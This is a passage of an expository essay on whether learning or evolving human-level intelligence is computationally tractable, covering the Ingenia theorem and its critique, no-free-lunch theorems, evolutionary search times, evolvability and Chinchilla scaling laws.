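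These results rule out an efficient method that learns every rule in such a class, but they leave open whether one could learn the rules that people follow. Engineers routinely train neural networks deeper than the theorem requires, and those networks still learn many useful rules. Humans don't learn to read encrypted messages from examples, so a human-level machine wouldn't have to either. A lower bound for human-level AI would require showing that human behaviour itself contains rules that are this hard to learn.

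### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved something close to this. They are mostly cognitive scientists and computer scientists, and they accept that human thought is a form of computation. What they deny is that anyone can feasibly build a human-like system by learning from data about humans.

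Their argument relies on the standard definition of tractability. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that computers can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not they can find one that quickly. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates the difference with a salad bar. If good ingredients can taste terrible together, someone looking for the best salad from 30 ingredients may have to consider 1,073,741,823 combinations. If judging each salad takes a second, judging them all takes about 34 years.

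A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method.

In van Rooij and colleagues' thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia tries to build a human-like system under ideal conditions. She has error-free data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. They call her problem AI-by-Learning:

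- A situation is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of m bits.
- For each situation s, some of the possible behaviours B are human-like. They form the set B_s.
- Ingenia can draw pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D.
- She has to find a program of at most K bits that chooses a human-like behaviour with probability at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), where |B_s|/|B| is the score for choosing at random.
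- Her method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n).

Both ε and δ can be small, as long as they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, for example, the program would have to beat random choice by only one in a million. A suitable program is also guaranteed to exist and may run quickly, since the argument requires only that finding it is hard.

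### The reduction

The proof compares AI-by-Learning with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no particular connection with humans. It starts with a source of n-bit strings, each with a yes-or-no label, and a size limit of k bits. One of two statements is true, and the task is to decide which:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
- No program of at most k bits is correct with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

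The excess over 1/2 in the second statement is tiny, about one in three billion when n = 1,000 and c = 0.5. Shuichi Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that distinguishing a perfectly predictable source from one that looks random to every short program is NP-hard, even though it may seem easy.

Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that Ingenia has an efficient learning method M, and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

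1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M on samples from the source to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If it clearly beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that no short program does better than chance.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has some non-negligible chance of finding a program that beats guessing, so enough runs make success almost certain. For example, if the chance were 1 percent per run, the probability that 700 runs all fail would be less than one in a thousand. If instead no short program can beat chance, then none of the programs M produces, which are at most k bits long, will do noticeably better than chance on a large enough test. Either way, the procedure gives the right answer with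 high probability.

The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially, so the whole procedure is efficient if M is. An efficient M would give us an efficient randomised method for solving an NP-hard problem, which most researchers consider impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M can't exist, a result they call the Ingenia theorem.

They argue that the real problem is at least as hard as Ingenia's, because real engineers have worse data and higher standards than she does. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that current systems are "decoys" that look human-like only in undemanding tests. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building language, reasoning and perception separately. If engineers could build the parts and combine them efficiently, they would have an efficient method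 for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

They also say that existing systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because there are about 1e301 strings of 1,000 bits, and a system that made a mistake on only one in a million of them would still be wrong on about 1e295.

### Which distribution the proof covers

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), which appeared first as a preprint and in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. He argues that the letter D has two meanings in the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, they run her method on whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance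 supplies, which can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from.

A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on those other distributions. The procedure would then give wrong answers to Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The reduction works only if M learns from every efficiently sampled distribution. The theorem then implies that no efficient method can learn every rule that an efficient program can follow. Guerzhoy accepts that conclusion, but points out that computer scientists have known it in essence since Valiant's work in 1984. It also follows from the encryption results, under their own assumptions.

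Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and neural networks have been able to classify them well since 2012. The only property of human behaviour that the proof uses is that an efficient program can sample it, so the same steps would "prove" that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. In case ImageNet really is intractable and engineers were lucky, he gives an easier example. The proof would also make it intractable to learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

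He also disputes the claim that Ingenia's problem is no harder than the real one. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard for success. But they made it harder by requiring her method to work for arbitrary distributions, and they didn't show that learning from an arbitrary distribution is never harder than learning from human data. Guerzhoy compares this with logic puzzles in which someone has to satisfy a list of conditions at once. The general problem is NP-hard, but puzzles whose conditions each involve only two variables are easy, so the general result doesn't show whether a particular kind of puzzle is hard.

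This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The low standard for success also makes the theorem's application to humans look implausible. Written text is a form of human behaviour, and Lotfi and colleagues' compression bounds show that a version of LLaMA2 predicts it far better than random guessing would, at least in contexts from its dataset. This result covers only one size, so it cannot refute a claim about growth. Still, if human text behaved like the hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance, models' predictions should get closer to guessing as contexts get longer, but in practice they usually improve.

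### Three obstacles to a repair

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning human behaviour is tractable. A different proof might show that it is intractable, but he sees three obstacles to finding one.

A mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of it. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes they respond to have the regularities of natural images. Someone could try to prove that the distribution of situations and behaviours is nevertheless "almost" arbitrary. Guerzhoy thinks such a proof would be very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues don't provide one. Their restriction to efficiently sampled distributions excludes too little, because it still allows behaviours produced by a cryptographic function that no human could compute mentally.

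Another approach would be to look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, including encryption algorithms, so perhaps the record of what they do contains examples as hard as those of Kearns and Valiant. Guerzhoy raises several difficulties:

- People have limited working memory and often need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include what they write down, the rule may be much easier to learn.
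- If the data leave out the written steps, the problem may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. Nobody can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message, but this isn't a failure to learn human intelligence.
- People may follow only known algorithms and close variants of them. If the training data contain computer code for those algorithms, a learner may not have to work them out from inputs and outputs.

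The written steps can make parity much easier to learn. Suppose each example includes a running count, marked odd or even, of the 1s found so far in the secret positions. A position is in the secret set if the mark changes whenever that bit is a 1. The learner can check each position separately, and simple averages are enough even if some of the marks are wrong. For n = 100, a problem that needed more than 1e24 queries becomes 100 easy ones. Anyone repairing the proof would therefore have to identify behaviour that remains hard to learn even with all the natural evidence available, and explain why a human-like system has to reproduce it.

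Inductive bias is the remaining obstacle to proving that human behaviour is unlearnable. A learner that does badly on most distributions may do well on the one that matters because its built-in biases suit that distribution. Convolutional networks, for example, are particularly good at learning from natural images because their design suits the images' structure. The no-free-lunch theorems about search don't prevent this, since they concern performance across all problems. A proof of unlearnability would have to rule out every bias that might suit human behaviour. At the extreme, a "learner" could ignore its data and print a human-like program that its designers had built in. It would be fast, and all the difficulty would lie in designing it, but NP-hardness doesn't measure that difficulty for a single task of fixed size.

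### The claim restated

van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the original claim. They write that the earlier paper showed that training AI systems up to human-level cognition is intractable, and that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI this way. The main text cites the theorem as established and doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

Van Rooij and Guest make an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. They emphasise that human abilities such as reasoning, planning and communication are domain-general: people can apply them to an open-ended range of situations. Researchers have found that formal models of these abilities either handle a limited range of inputs efficiently or handle a wide range but need an intractable amount of computation. According to van Rooij and Guest, nobody has produced a model that is both general and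 tractable.

The best answer to Guerzhoy probably also starts from domain-generality. If people can respond sensibly to almost anything, the distribution of their behaviour might be varied enough to include hard cases. But variety alone doesn't make a rule hard to learn. There are 1e301 parity rules on 1,000 bits, and without noise Gaussian elimination finds any of them quickly. The record of formal models is evidence that general intelligence is hard to describe, and it gives some reason to doubt confident predictions of rapid progress. It isn't a lower bound, because the researchers could only analyse the models they had thought of. The 2024 paper allows that all human thinking may be tractable, in which case an efficient program for it exists but nobody has written it.

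### P = NP or luck

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments of this kind by what they claim about human-level language: that no computer can produce it, that producing it takes too much computation, that language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data, that they can't represent it, or that it isn't a computational process at all. He classifies the Ingenia theorem as an argument about learning, and finds that a surprising number of informal arguments are also about learning.

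Arguments about intractability usually assume that P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy thinks this assumption creates a problem for anyone who believes that humans are purely physical. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Such luck might not be surprising, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had happened (an observation selection effect). But Guerzhoy finds P = NP easier to accept than an exponentially unlikely event.

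Accepting that P = NP would be a large concession. In William Gasarch's 2019 poll, 88 percent of respondents believed that P and NP are different, as did 99 percent of those he counted as experts. If P = NP, there are polynomial-time methods for breaking public-key encryption, finding parity rules in noisy data, and finding a short, efficient program that fits a set of examples. The last of these would remove the obstacle in the Ingenia theorem, so anyone who used P = NP to explain human existence would have to give up the claim that learning human behaviour is intractable.

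The dilemma is stronger against the broad claim in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract, that creating human-level minds is intractable, than against the narrower claim about learning from human behaviour. Evolution produced human minds without using recordings of human behaviour, so it doesn't show that learning from such recordings is feasible.

Even against the broad claim, the dilemma omits a possibility. Evolution had to succeed only once, at one size, and a problem can still be solvable at that size even if the computation it requires grows exponentially. If finding a design for a human-level mind took 2^140 operations, or about 1.4e42, evolution could have found one within Erdil's ceiling, without P = NP and without exceptional luck. That is more than 1e15 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

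## How far blind search can get

Someone who doesn't know how to design a human-level machine could still try programs until one works. Blind search does this without using earlier results to choose what to try next. It takes no insight, so the compute it needs is an upper bound on the compute needed to find a suitable program. Some well-known theorems seem to imply that no other search method does better.

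### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the most famous of these results in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They consider a finite list of candidates, each with a score. A search examines one candidate at a time, never repeats one, and may use the scores it has already seen to choose the next. All such searches do equally well on average over all possible assignments of scores.

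Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, each scoring 0 or 1, and we want to find one that scores 1. There are eight possible assignments of scores. Whichever candidate we try first, it scores 1 in four of them. In two of the other four, the second candidate we try scores 1, and in one of the remaining two, the third does. In the eighth assignment, every candidate scores 0. A rule such as "if A scores 0, try C" can change which assignments give us a 1 on a particular try, but not how many do.

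In 1996, Wolpert had published a similar theorem about learning. Suppose a rule labels each of the four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 with a 0 or a 1, and a learner sees the first three labels. For every rule that labels 11 with a 1, another rule gives the same first three labels but labels 11 with a 0. Any learner is therefore right about the unseen input for exactly half of the 16 rules. In larger problems too, every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs averages 50 percent across all possible rules.

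Giving every rule equal weight is equivalent to flipping a coin for each label, so past labels contain no information about future ones. Nearly all such rules lack any pattern. For example, the chance that a random string of a million bits has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the string is at most about 1.6e-30. An average over all rules is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, and it provides little information about performance on photographs or English sentences, which have a great deal of structure. Guerzhoy calls the success of learning from experience a contingent fact about the universe, so anyone who argues that it must fail needs evidence about our universe.

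In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found evidence that real data and neural networks share a preference for simplicity. They used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections, which would have been impossible if the labels were random. They also took tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained image-recognition networks on the resulting images. The networks did well, although the images looked nothing like photographs. A bound on the networks' error, based only on how far the networks could be compressed, came close to the actual error.

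Language models showed the same preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that GPT-3 gave to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even GPT-2 models with random parameters, before any training, produced simple ten-bit strings far more often than complicated ones. Such a model can predict the next bit of a simple string better than chance, though its average accuracy over all 1,024 ten-bit strings must be exactly 50 percent. The researchers attribute the preference mostly to the networks' design rather than to the algorithm that trains them.

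This seems enough to explain why the no-free-lunch theorems don't prevent learning, but it doesn't show how much compute learning takes. A rule with a short description, such as Kearns and Valiant's decryption program, can still be infeasible to find. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the networks behind current language models, spend a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't run many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

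### Trying every program

If some L-bit program produces human-level AI, a search through all programs of that length will find it within 2^L trials. The table shows the maximum program length that such a search can cover with various amounts of computation. In one column, each trial takes a single operation, which is unrealistically few. In the other, each takes 1e24 operations, Erdil's figure for training one brain. That would be more realistic if the candidates were learning algorithms that had to be trained before they could be evaluated.

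| Budget | Operations | Program length at 1 operation per trial | Program length at 1e24 operations per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training | 5e26 | 89 bits | 9 bits |
| Evolution's nervous systems (Cotra's estimate) | 1e41 | 136 bits | 56 bits |
| Erdil's ceiling for evolution | 1e45 | 149 bits | 70 bits |

Eighty-nine bits are about 11 characters of ordinary text, and 136 bits are 17. The shortest interesting programs are much longer. Goldblum and colleagues mention that a nearly state-of-the-art image-recognition network fits in 280 characters of code. That is 2,240 bits at eight bits per character, or about 1e674 candidates. Even if code were so predictable that each character held only one bit of information, there would be 2e84 candidates. The code also relies on a large software library, and the network it describes still needs training.

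Faster computers barely help, because each doubling of computation adds only one bit to the longest program that blind search could find. If computation keeps growing about fivefold a year, as it has recently, that length would grow by 2.3 bits a year.

Another difficulty is that some programs never stop. A search that runs each program to the end before starting the next will get stuck, and no general method can identify the endless programs in advance. Leonid Levin solved this in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) by running all programs in parallel and giving shorter ones more time. In round i of one version, the search runs each program of L bits, for every L up to i, for 2^(i − L) steps, then checks any answers. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, so round i takes at most 2^i steps. If a program of L bits can find and verify an answer in t steps,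 the search finishes within about 4 × 2^L × t steps.

If a 30-bit program solves a problem in a billion steps, Levin's search takes at most about 4e18 steps. The factor of 2^L depends on the program's length but not on the size of the problem, so as problems get larger, the search's running time grows at the same rate as that of the fastest possible method. If P = NP, Levin's search already finds solutions in polynomial time to every problem in NP that has one, and nobody needs to discover a better algorithm. The search is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor is about 1e674 if the fast algorithm takes 2,240 bits to write down.

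Levin's method also requires a quick and reliable way to check answers. A factorisation is easy to check, but nobody has a formal test for human-level intelligence, and an informal one might take days per candidate. Enumeration still gives a valid upper bound of 2^L times the compute needed for one trial, where L is the length of the shortest program that is good enough. The bound is too large to be useful unless that program is far shorter than any known program of this kind.

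### Selection with partial credit

Evolution makes random changes, but what it tries next depends on which earlier changes survived. This can enormously reduce the number of possibilities it has to try. A typical bacterial gene is about 1,000 letters long, so there are 4^1,000, or about 1e602, possible sequences of that length. Suppose only one of them works perfectly, but each correct letter makes the organism slightly fitter, and selection keeps every improvement and rejects every setback. Evolution could then reach that sequence one letter at a time, after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

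If i letters of a 1,000-letter sequence are wrong, a random mutation hits one of them with probability i/1,000 and corrects it one time in three, so the next improvement takes about 3,000/i mutations. A random sequence has about 750 wrong letters, and adding up the waiting times from i = 750 down to i = 1 gives about 22,000 mutations. In a large population, different organisms can test different letters at once. *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Wilke, 2014) cites a result by Herbert Wilf and Warren Ewens that the time on such a smooth landscape grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

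Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, helps a population combine improvements that arose separately. Without it, two useful mutations in different organisms compete, and a single lineage has to acquire both, one after the other. But according to *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014), recombination shortens a search by at most a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. If a search would take 1e65 generations, making it a thousand times faster would still leave 1e62, which makes no practical difference.

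How far blind search can get depends mostly on whether useful intermediate forms exist. Parity rules have none, since partly correct guesses earn no credit, but biology clearly has many. Wilke points to simulations in which digital organisms evolved complex functions through simpler ones, and to an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He also cites a laboratory population of *E. coli* that became able to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. He thinks such experiments show that sophisticated new functions can evolve within a few thousand generations, although the *E. coli* took over 30,000.

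### Drifting across a flat landscape

Biologists describe these situations with fitness landscapes, in which each genetic sequence is a location, its fitness is the height, and neighbouring sequences differ by one mutation. Chatterjee and colleagues asked how long evolution takes to find a new function if the landscape is flat until the function starts to work.

In the basic model, mutations arise and spread one at a time. The target is a "broad peak", which consists of a central sequence and every sequence that differs from it in at most a fraction c of its L letters. Outside the peak, selection favors no sequence over another, so the population drifts at random.

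The result depends on whether the sequence drifts toward the central sequence or away from it. Suppose the two differ in i of their L letters. A random mutation corrects a letter with probability i/(3L), since it has to hit a wrong letter and change it to the right one of three alternatives. It spoils a correct letter with probability (L − i)/L. These probabilities are equal when three quarters of the letters are wrong. When fewer are wrong, a mutation is more likely to spoil a letter than to correct one. When half are wrong, it is three times as likely.

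Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the average search time is exponential in L if c is below 3/4, and polynomial if it is 3/4 or more. Their supplement, *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, gives the average number of generations:

| Sequence length | Up to 1/3 of letters wrong | Up to 1/2 wrong | Up to 3/4 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0e18 | 7.4e7 | 183 |
| 1,000 | 5.9e170 | 1.3e65 | 2,666 |

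Bacteria have had at most about 1e14 generations since life began. Even if 1e24 independent populations each searched sequences of 1,000 letters for a peak that tolerates errors in half the letters, the chance that any of them would succeed in that time is below 1e-26. If there were m peaks of this width, placed at random, the average time to find one would be at least e^125/m, or about 2e54/m, generations. Lowering that minimum to 1e14 generations would take around 1e40 peaks.

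To avoid an exponential search time, they propose a "regeneration process", in which some mechanism, such as gene duplication, keeps producing new starting sequences only k mutations from the target. Most attempts drift away from the target, so the average time for one attempt is still exponential. But each attempt has a chance of at least (1/(4L))^k of going straight to the target. For L = 1,000 and k = 2, that is one in 16 million, and 1.6e10 attempts make failure practically impossible. Each additional mutation multiplies the required number of attempts by 4,000, so the starting sequences have to be very close to the target.

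Wilke finds this close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes that allow it to succeed. He compares the exponential-time argument with the creationist William Dembski's use of the no-free-lunch theorems to claim that evolution is no better than random trials. The answer to both is that evolution takes place on biological landscapes, which are often smooth enough to climb. He thinks how long real evolution takes is an empirical question that more theory can't settle.

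His criticism applies to the paper's biological claims more than to its mathematics. The supplement also finds the same sharp transition between polynomial and exponential times in landscapes with a slope outside the peak. A weak slope is not enough, because at the edge of a peak that tolerates errors in half the letters, selection has to favour helpful mutations over harmful ones by more than three to one just to cancel the drift. So the model still shows that a search needs either a slope steep enough to follow or a repeatable starting point near the goal.

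Blind search can also succeed if solutions are common. According to the supplement, about one in 1e13 short RNA sequences is a peak. A large population of microbes could test that many at random, but this fails for long sequences unless solutions are about as common among them.

### Slopes that take too long to climb

A search can have an improving step available from almost every point and still take exponentially long to reach a peak. Artem Kaznatcheev showed this for evolution in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). Biologists had usually assumed that a population in a constant environment soon reaches a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation can improve. According to *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019), Kaznatcheev found biologically reasonable families of fitness landscapes where a population can't reach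 a local peak in polynomial time.

To see how a climb can be so long, take three genes with two versions each, 0 and 1, and let fitness increase along this sequence:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100.

Each step changes one gene and raises fitness, and the only peak is the genotype 100. A population at 000 could reach it with one mutation, but if it keeps taking the wrong improvements, it will visit the other six genotypes first. Adding a gene doubles the path, because the population goes through the old sequence, changes the new gene, and then goes through the old sequence in reverse. With 100 genes, the long path has about 1.3e30 steps.

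A climber that always takes the biggest improvement handles this example easily, going straight from 000 to 100. Other landscapes defeat that strategy, and some defeat every strategy that only goes uphill. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built one from a chain of eight-gene blocks. From a particular starting point, every uphill path is exponentially long. The interactions between the genes are sparse, since the genes fit in a line of overlapping groups of at most four, with every interaction inside some group. Methods that don't have to climb can solve such problems efficiently by working through the groups in order, so the difficulty comes from moving only uphill.

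There is also evidence that no algorithm can efficiently find a local peak on every landscape, even if genes interact only in pairs. This follows if PLS, the class of problems that amount to finding a local peak, contains problems that no polynomial-time method can solve, as most researchers believe.

Other structures make climbing easy. If each gene has a best version regardless of the others, a climb through n genes takes at most n steps. If the genes interact in pairs and the interactions form a tree, it takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, which is 5,050 for 100 genes. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, studied landscapes where the genes can be ordered so that the best version of each depends only on earlier ones. A climb that picks improvements at random reaches the peak quickly on all of these landscapes, but one that always picks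 the biggest improvement can take exponentially long. This slow case matters for biology because researchers often use the biggest-improvement rule to model large populations with rare mutations.

According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, Kaznatcheev argues that fitness can keep increasing on hard landscapes for an effectively unlimited time, with gains that shrink slowly, as they do in long-running experiments with bacteria. His result is about reaching a fitness peak, and human-level intelligence doesn't have to be one, so a population could pass that level long before it ran out of improvements. On other landscapes it might not get there in any realistic time, and we can't tell which case applies without knowing the landscape.

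### What selection can learn

Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) treats evolution as a form of learning. In its model, an ideal rule f gives the best response, +1 or −1, to each situation x. An organism follows its own rule r, and its fitness is the average of r(x) × f(x) over the situations it meets. Fitness is 1 if the organism always responds ideally and about 0 if it guesses.

In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and the fitness of each is estimated from a limited number of experiences. Selection picks a mutant that is noticeably better, or a roughly equal one if none is better. A class of rules is evolvable if a single mutation procedure reaches nearly perfect fitness in a polynomial number of generations, whichever rule in the class is ideal. Valiant showed, for example, that rules of the form "respond if all of these features are present" are evolvable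 when the features occur independently, each half the time.

Vitaly Feldman found in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those a learner can learn from correlational statistical queries, as *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) and *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) both state. In these queries, which are a restricted form of Kearns's statistical queries, the learner picks a function φ of the situation x and receives the approximate average of φ(x) × f(x).

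Evolution can't do more than this because a mutant's fitness is itself a correlation between its rule and the ideal one, so a learner with these queries can simulate evolution by asking for the fitness of every mutant. To show that evolution can do as much, Feldman built an evolutionary process that imitates any such learner. Roughly, a mutant's responses are shifted slightly towards φ. If φ correlates with the ideal behaviour, that mutant does better and survives, which answers the query. Its descendants' genes encode both the answer and the next query.

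The equivalence still holds under changes to the model. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends it to ideal behaviours that change slowly, and to evolution in which fitness never falls by much. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, found many processes in which fitness never falls at all. Fitness in these processes is measured by the squared error of graded responses, which gives more partial credit than counting right and wrong answers.

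Parity rules are therefore not evolvable. But the theorem concerns whole classes of rules, so it doesn't show whether intelligence is evolvable. Its positive half also may not apply to biological evolution, because Feldman's mutations are designed to carry out a particular learning algorithm, and there's no evidence that biological mutations do anything similar.

Some theories hold that people think efficiently because evolution has fitted their minds to their surroundings, for example by giving them a toolbox of simple rules of thumb or many specialised modules. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that no polynomial-time process, random or not, can reliably find minds fitted in this way. Selecting for general problem-solving ability is tractable by comparison, but the resulting mind then has to solve the hard problems itself. As with the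 other worst-case results, "reliably" means across all the environments in the model, not just the one in which humans evolved.

### What a gradient adds

Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training, computes at each step whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and by how much. Selection has much less information to work with. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* describes fitness as a one-dimensional bottleneck, because all the feedback from the environment about an organism's design is reduced to a single number.

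For GPT-3, computing the corrections only triples the work of a prediction. A search that changed one parameter at a time would need 175 billion additional predictions to get the same information, roughly 6e10 times as much work. Randomly mutating all the parameters together works better, because about half of all sufficiently small mutations reduce the error. But a typical mutation that helps reduces the error by only about 1/500,000 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, because in so many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the best one. If the error depends on only a few combinations of parameters, random steps can safely be longer, and the disadvantage is smaller.

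How far the theorems about search apply to gradient descent varies:

- The no-free-lunch theorem for learning applies in full, but it matters as little for gradient descent as for any other method on data with structure.
- The cost of enumeration doesn't apply to the parameters. Gradient descent doesn't try out the 2^(2.8e12) possible settings of GPT-3's parameters, so the size of that number tells us nothing about the cost of training.
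- The limits on evolvability largely do apply. With labels of +1 and −1, each component of the gradient is the sum of an average that ignores the labels and a correlation between the labels and some function of the input. One step of gradient descent is therefore like asking one correlational query per parameter. If the distribution of inputs is known, Feldman's theorem implies that some evolutionary process can learn whatever gradient descent can learn efficiently with large batches and limited precision. It needs only polynomially more work, but a factor of 6e10 can easily hide in "polynomially".
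- The results about flat landscapes apply wherever the error is flat, since the gradient there is zero. Designers avoid this by choosing a measure of error with partial credit. If a language model raises the probability of the right word from 0.001 to 0.002, its error falls by one bit, even though it would still almost always guess wrong.
- Kaznatcheev's results apply only loosely, because they concern single changes to discrete genes. On a smooth error surface, gradient descent reaches a nearly flat point in a number of steps that doesn't directly depend on how many parameters there are. Finding a precise local minimum can be intractable, but nobody needs one to get a useful model. A nearly flat point may also have a high error, so this is no guarantee of success.

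Partial credit is harder to give when a model learns by trial and error on long tasks. If the model is rewarded only for complete success, and succeeds once in a billion attempts, it will need about a billion attempts before it has a success to learn from. Starting from a model that has already learned from text can make successes common enough for training to work. This resembles the regeneration process of Chatterjee and colleagues, because every attempt starts from the same place near the goal.

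Gradient descent also doesn't set the network's design, the training data or the training algorithm. People choose these partly by trial and error, so the limits on blind search apply again. Compute limits this search more than data does. Goldblum and colleagues consider picking the best of 100 million designs using 20,000 test examples. By the formula for noisy data, the winner's test score is within about 2.4 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 99 percent confidence (they give a looser limit of 3.4). But training all 100 million at GPT-3's scale would take 3e31 FLOP, about 30,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Developers avoid most of that compute by comparing designs in small training runs, which works only if the results carry over to large ones.

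## What measured learning curves imply

Small training runs can help predict the results of large ones because a language model's error usually falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute grow. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. It offers no guarantee like that of a PAC theorem, which proves that a certain number of examples is enough to learn any rule in a class. It also describes only one family of models trained on one kind of data. But its constants come from experiments, so researchers can use it to estimate how much data and compute a model needs to reach a given error.

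### The Chinchilla formula

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, trace these laws to work by Joel Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. The best-known version comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

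loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each seen once. The loss is the average error per token in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited data. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed larger models.

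Their fit had a mistake in it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published graph, and got different constants:

| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them. This also made the results look far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow error margins would have required about 600,000 training runs. For a model like Chinchilla, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts Hoffmann and colleagues' own advice. The corrected constants imply about 20. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that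 the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but this hardly affects the ratio.

Halving the data term in the corrected fit takes about 6.7 times as much data, whereas halving the error in the PAC formulas takes only twice as many examples if the data are noise-free and four times as many if they are noisy.

The 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters determines the model size for a given compute budget. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, or 120 × N² when D = 20N. A budget of 1e27 FLOP, roughly the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, therefore gives 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.82 + 0.022 + 0.019, or about 1.86. Developers rarely follow the ratio exactly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that a smaller model trained on more tokens is a better choice when the cost of running it is included.

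### From loss to human level

A loss of 1.86 doesn't show what a model can do. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to find out, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. It assumes that a model is at least as competent as a human expert if an expert judge can't tell their work apart. For example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a chess program's play from another grandmaster's, the program must be about as good as a grandmaster, because few games last that long.

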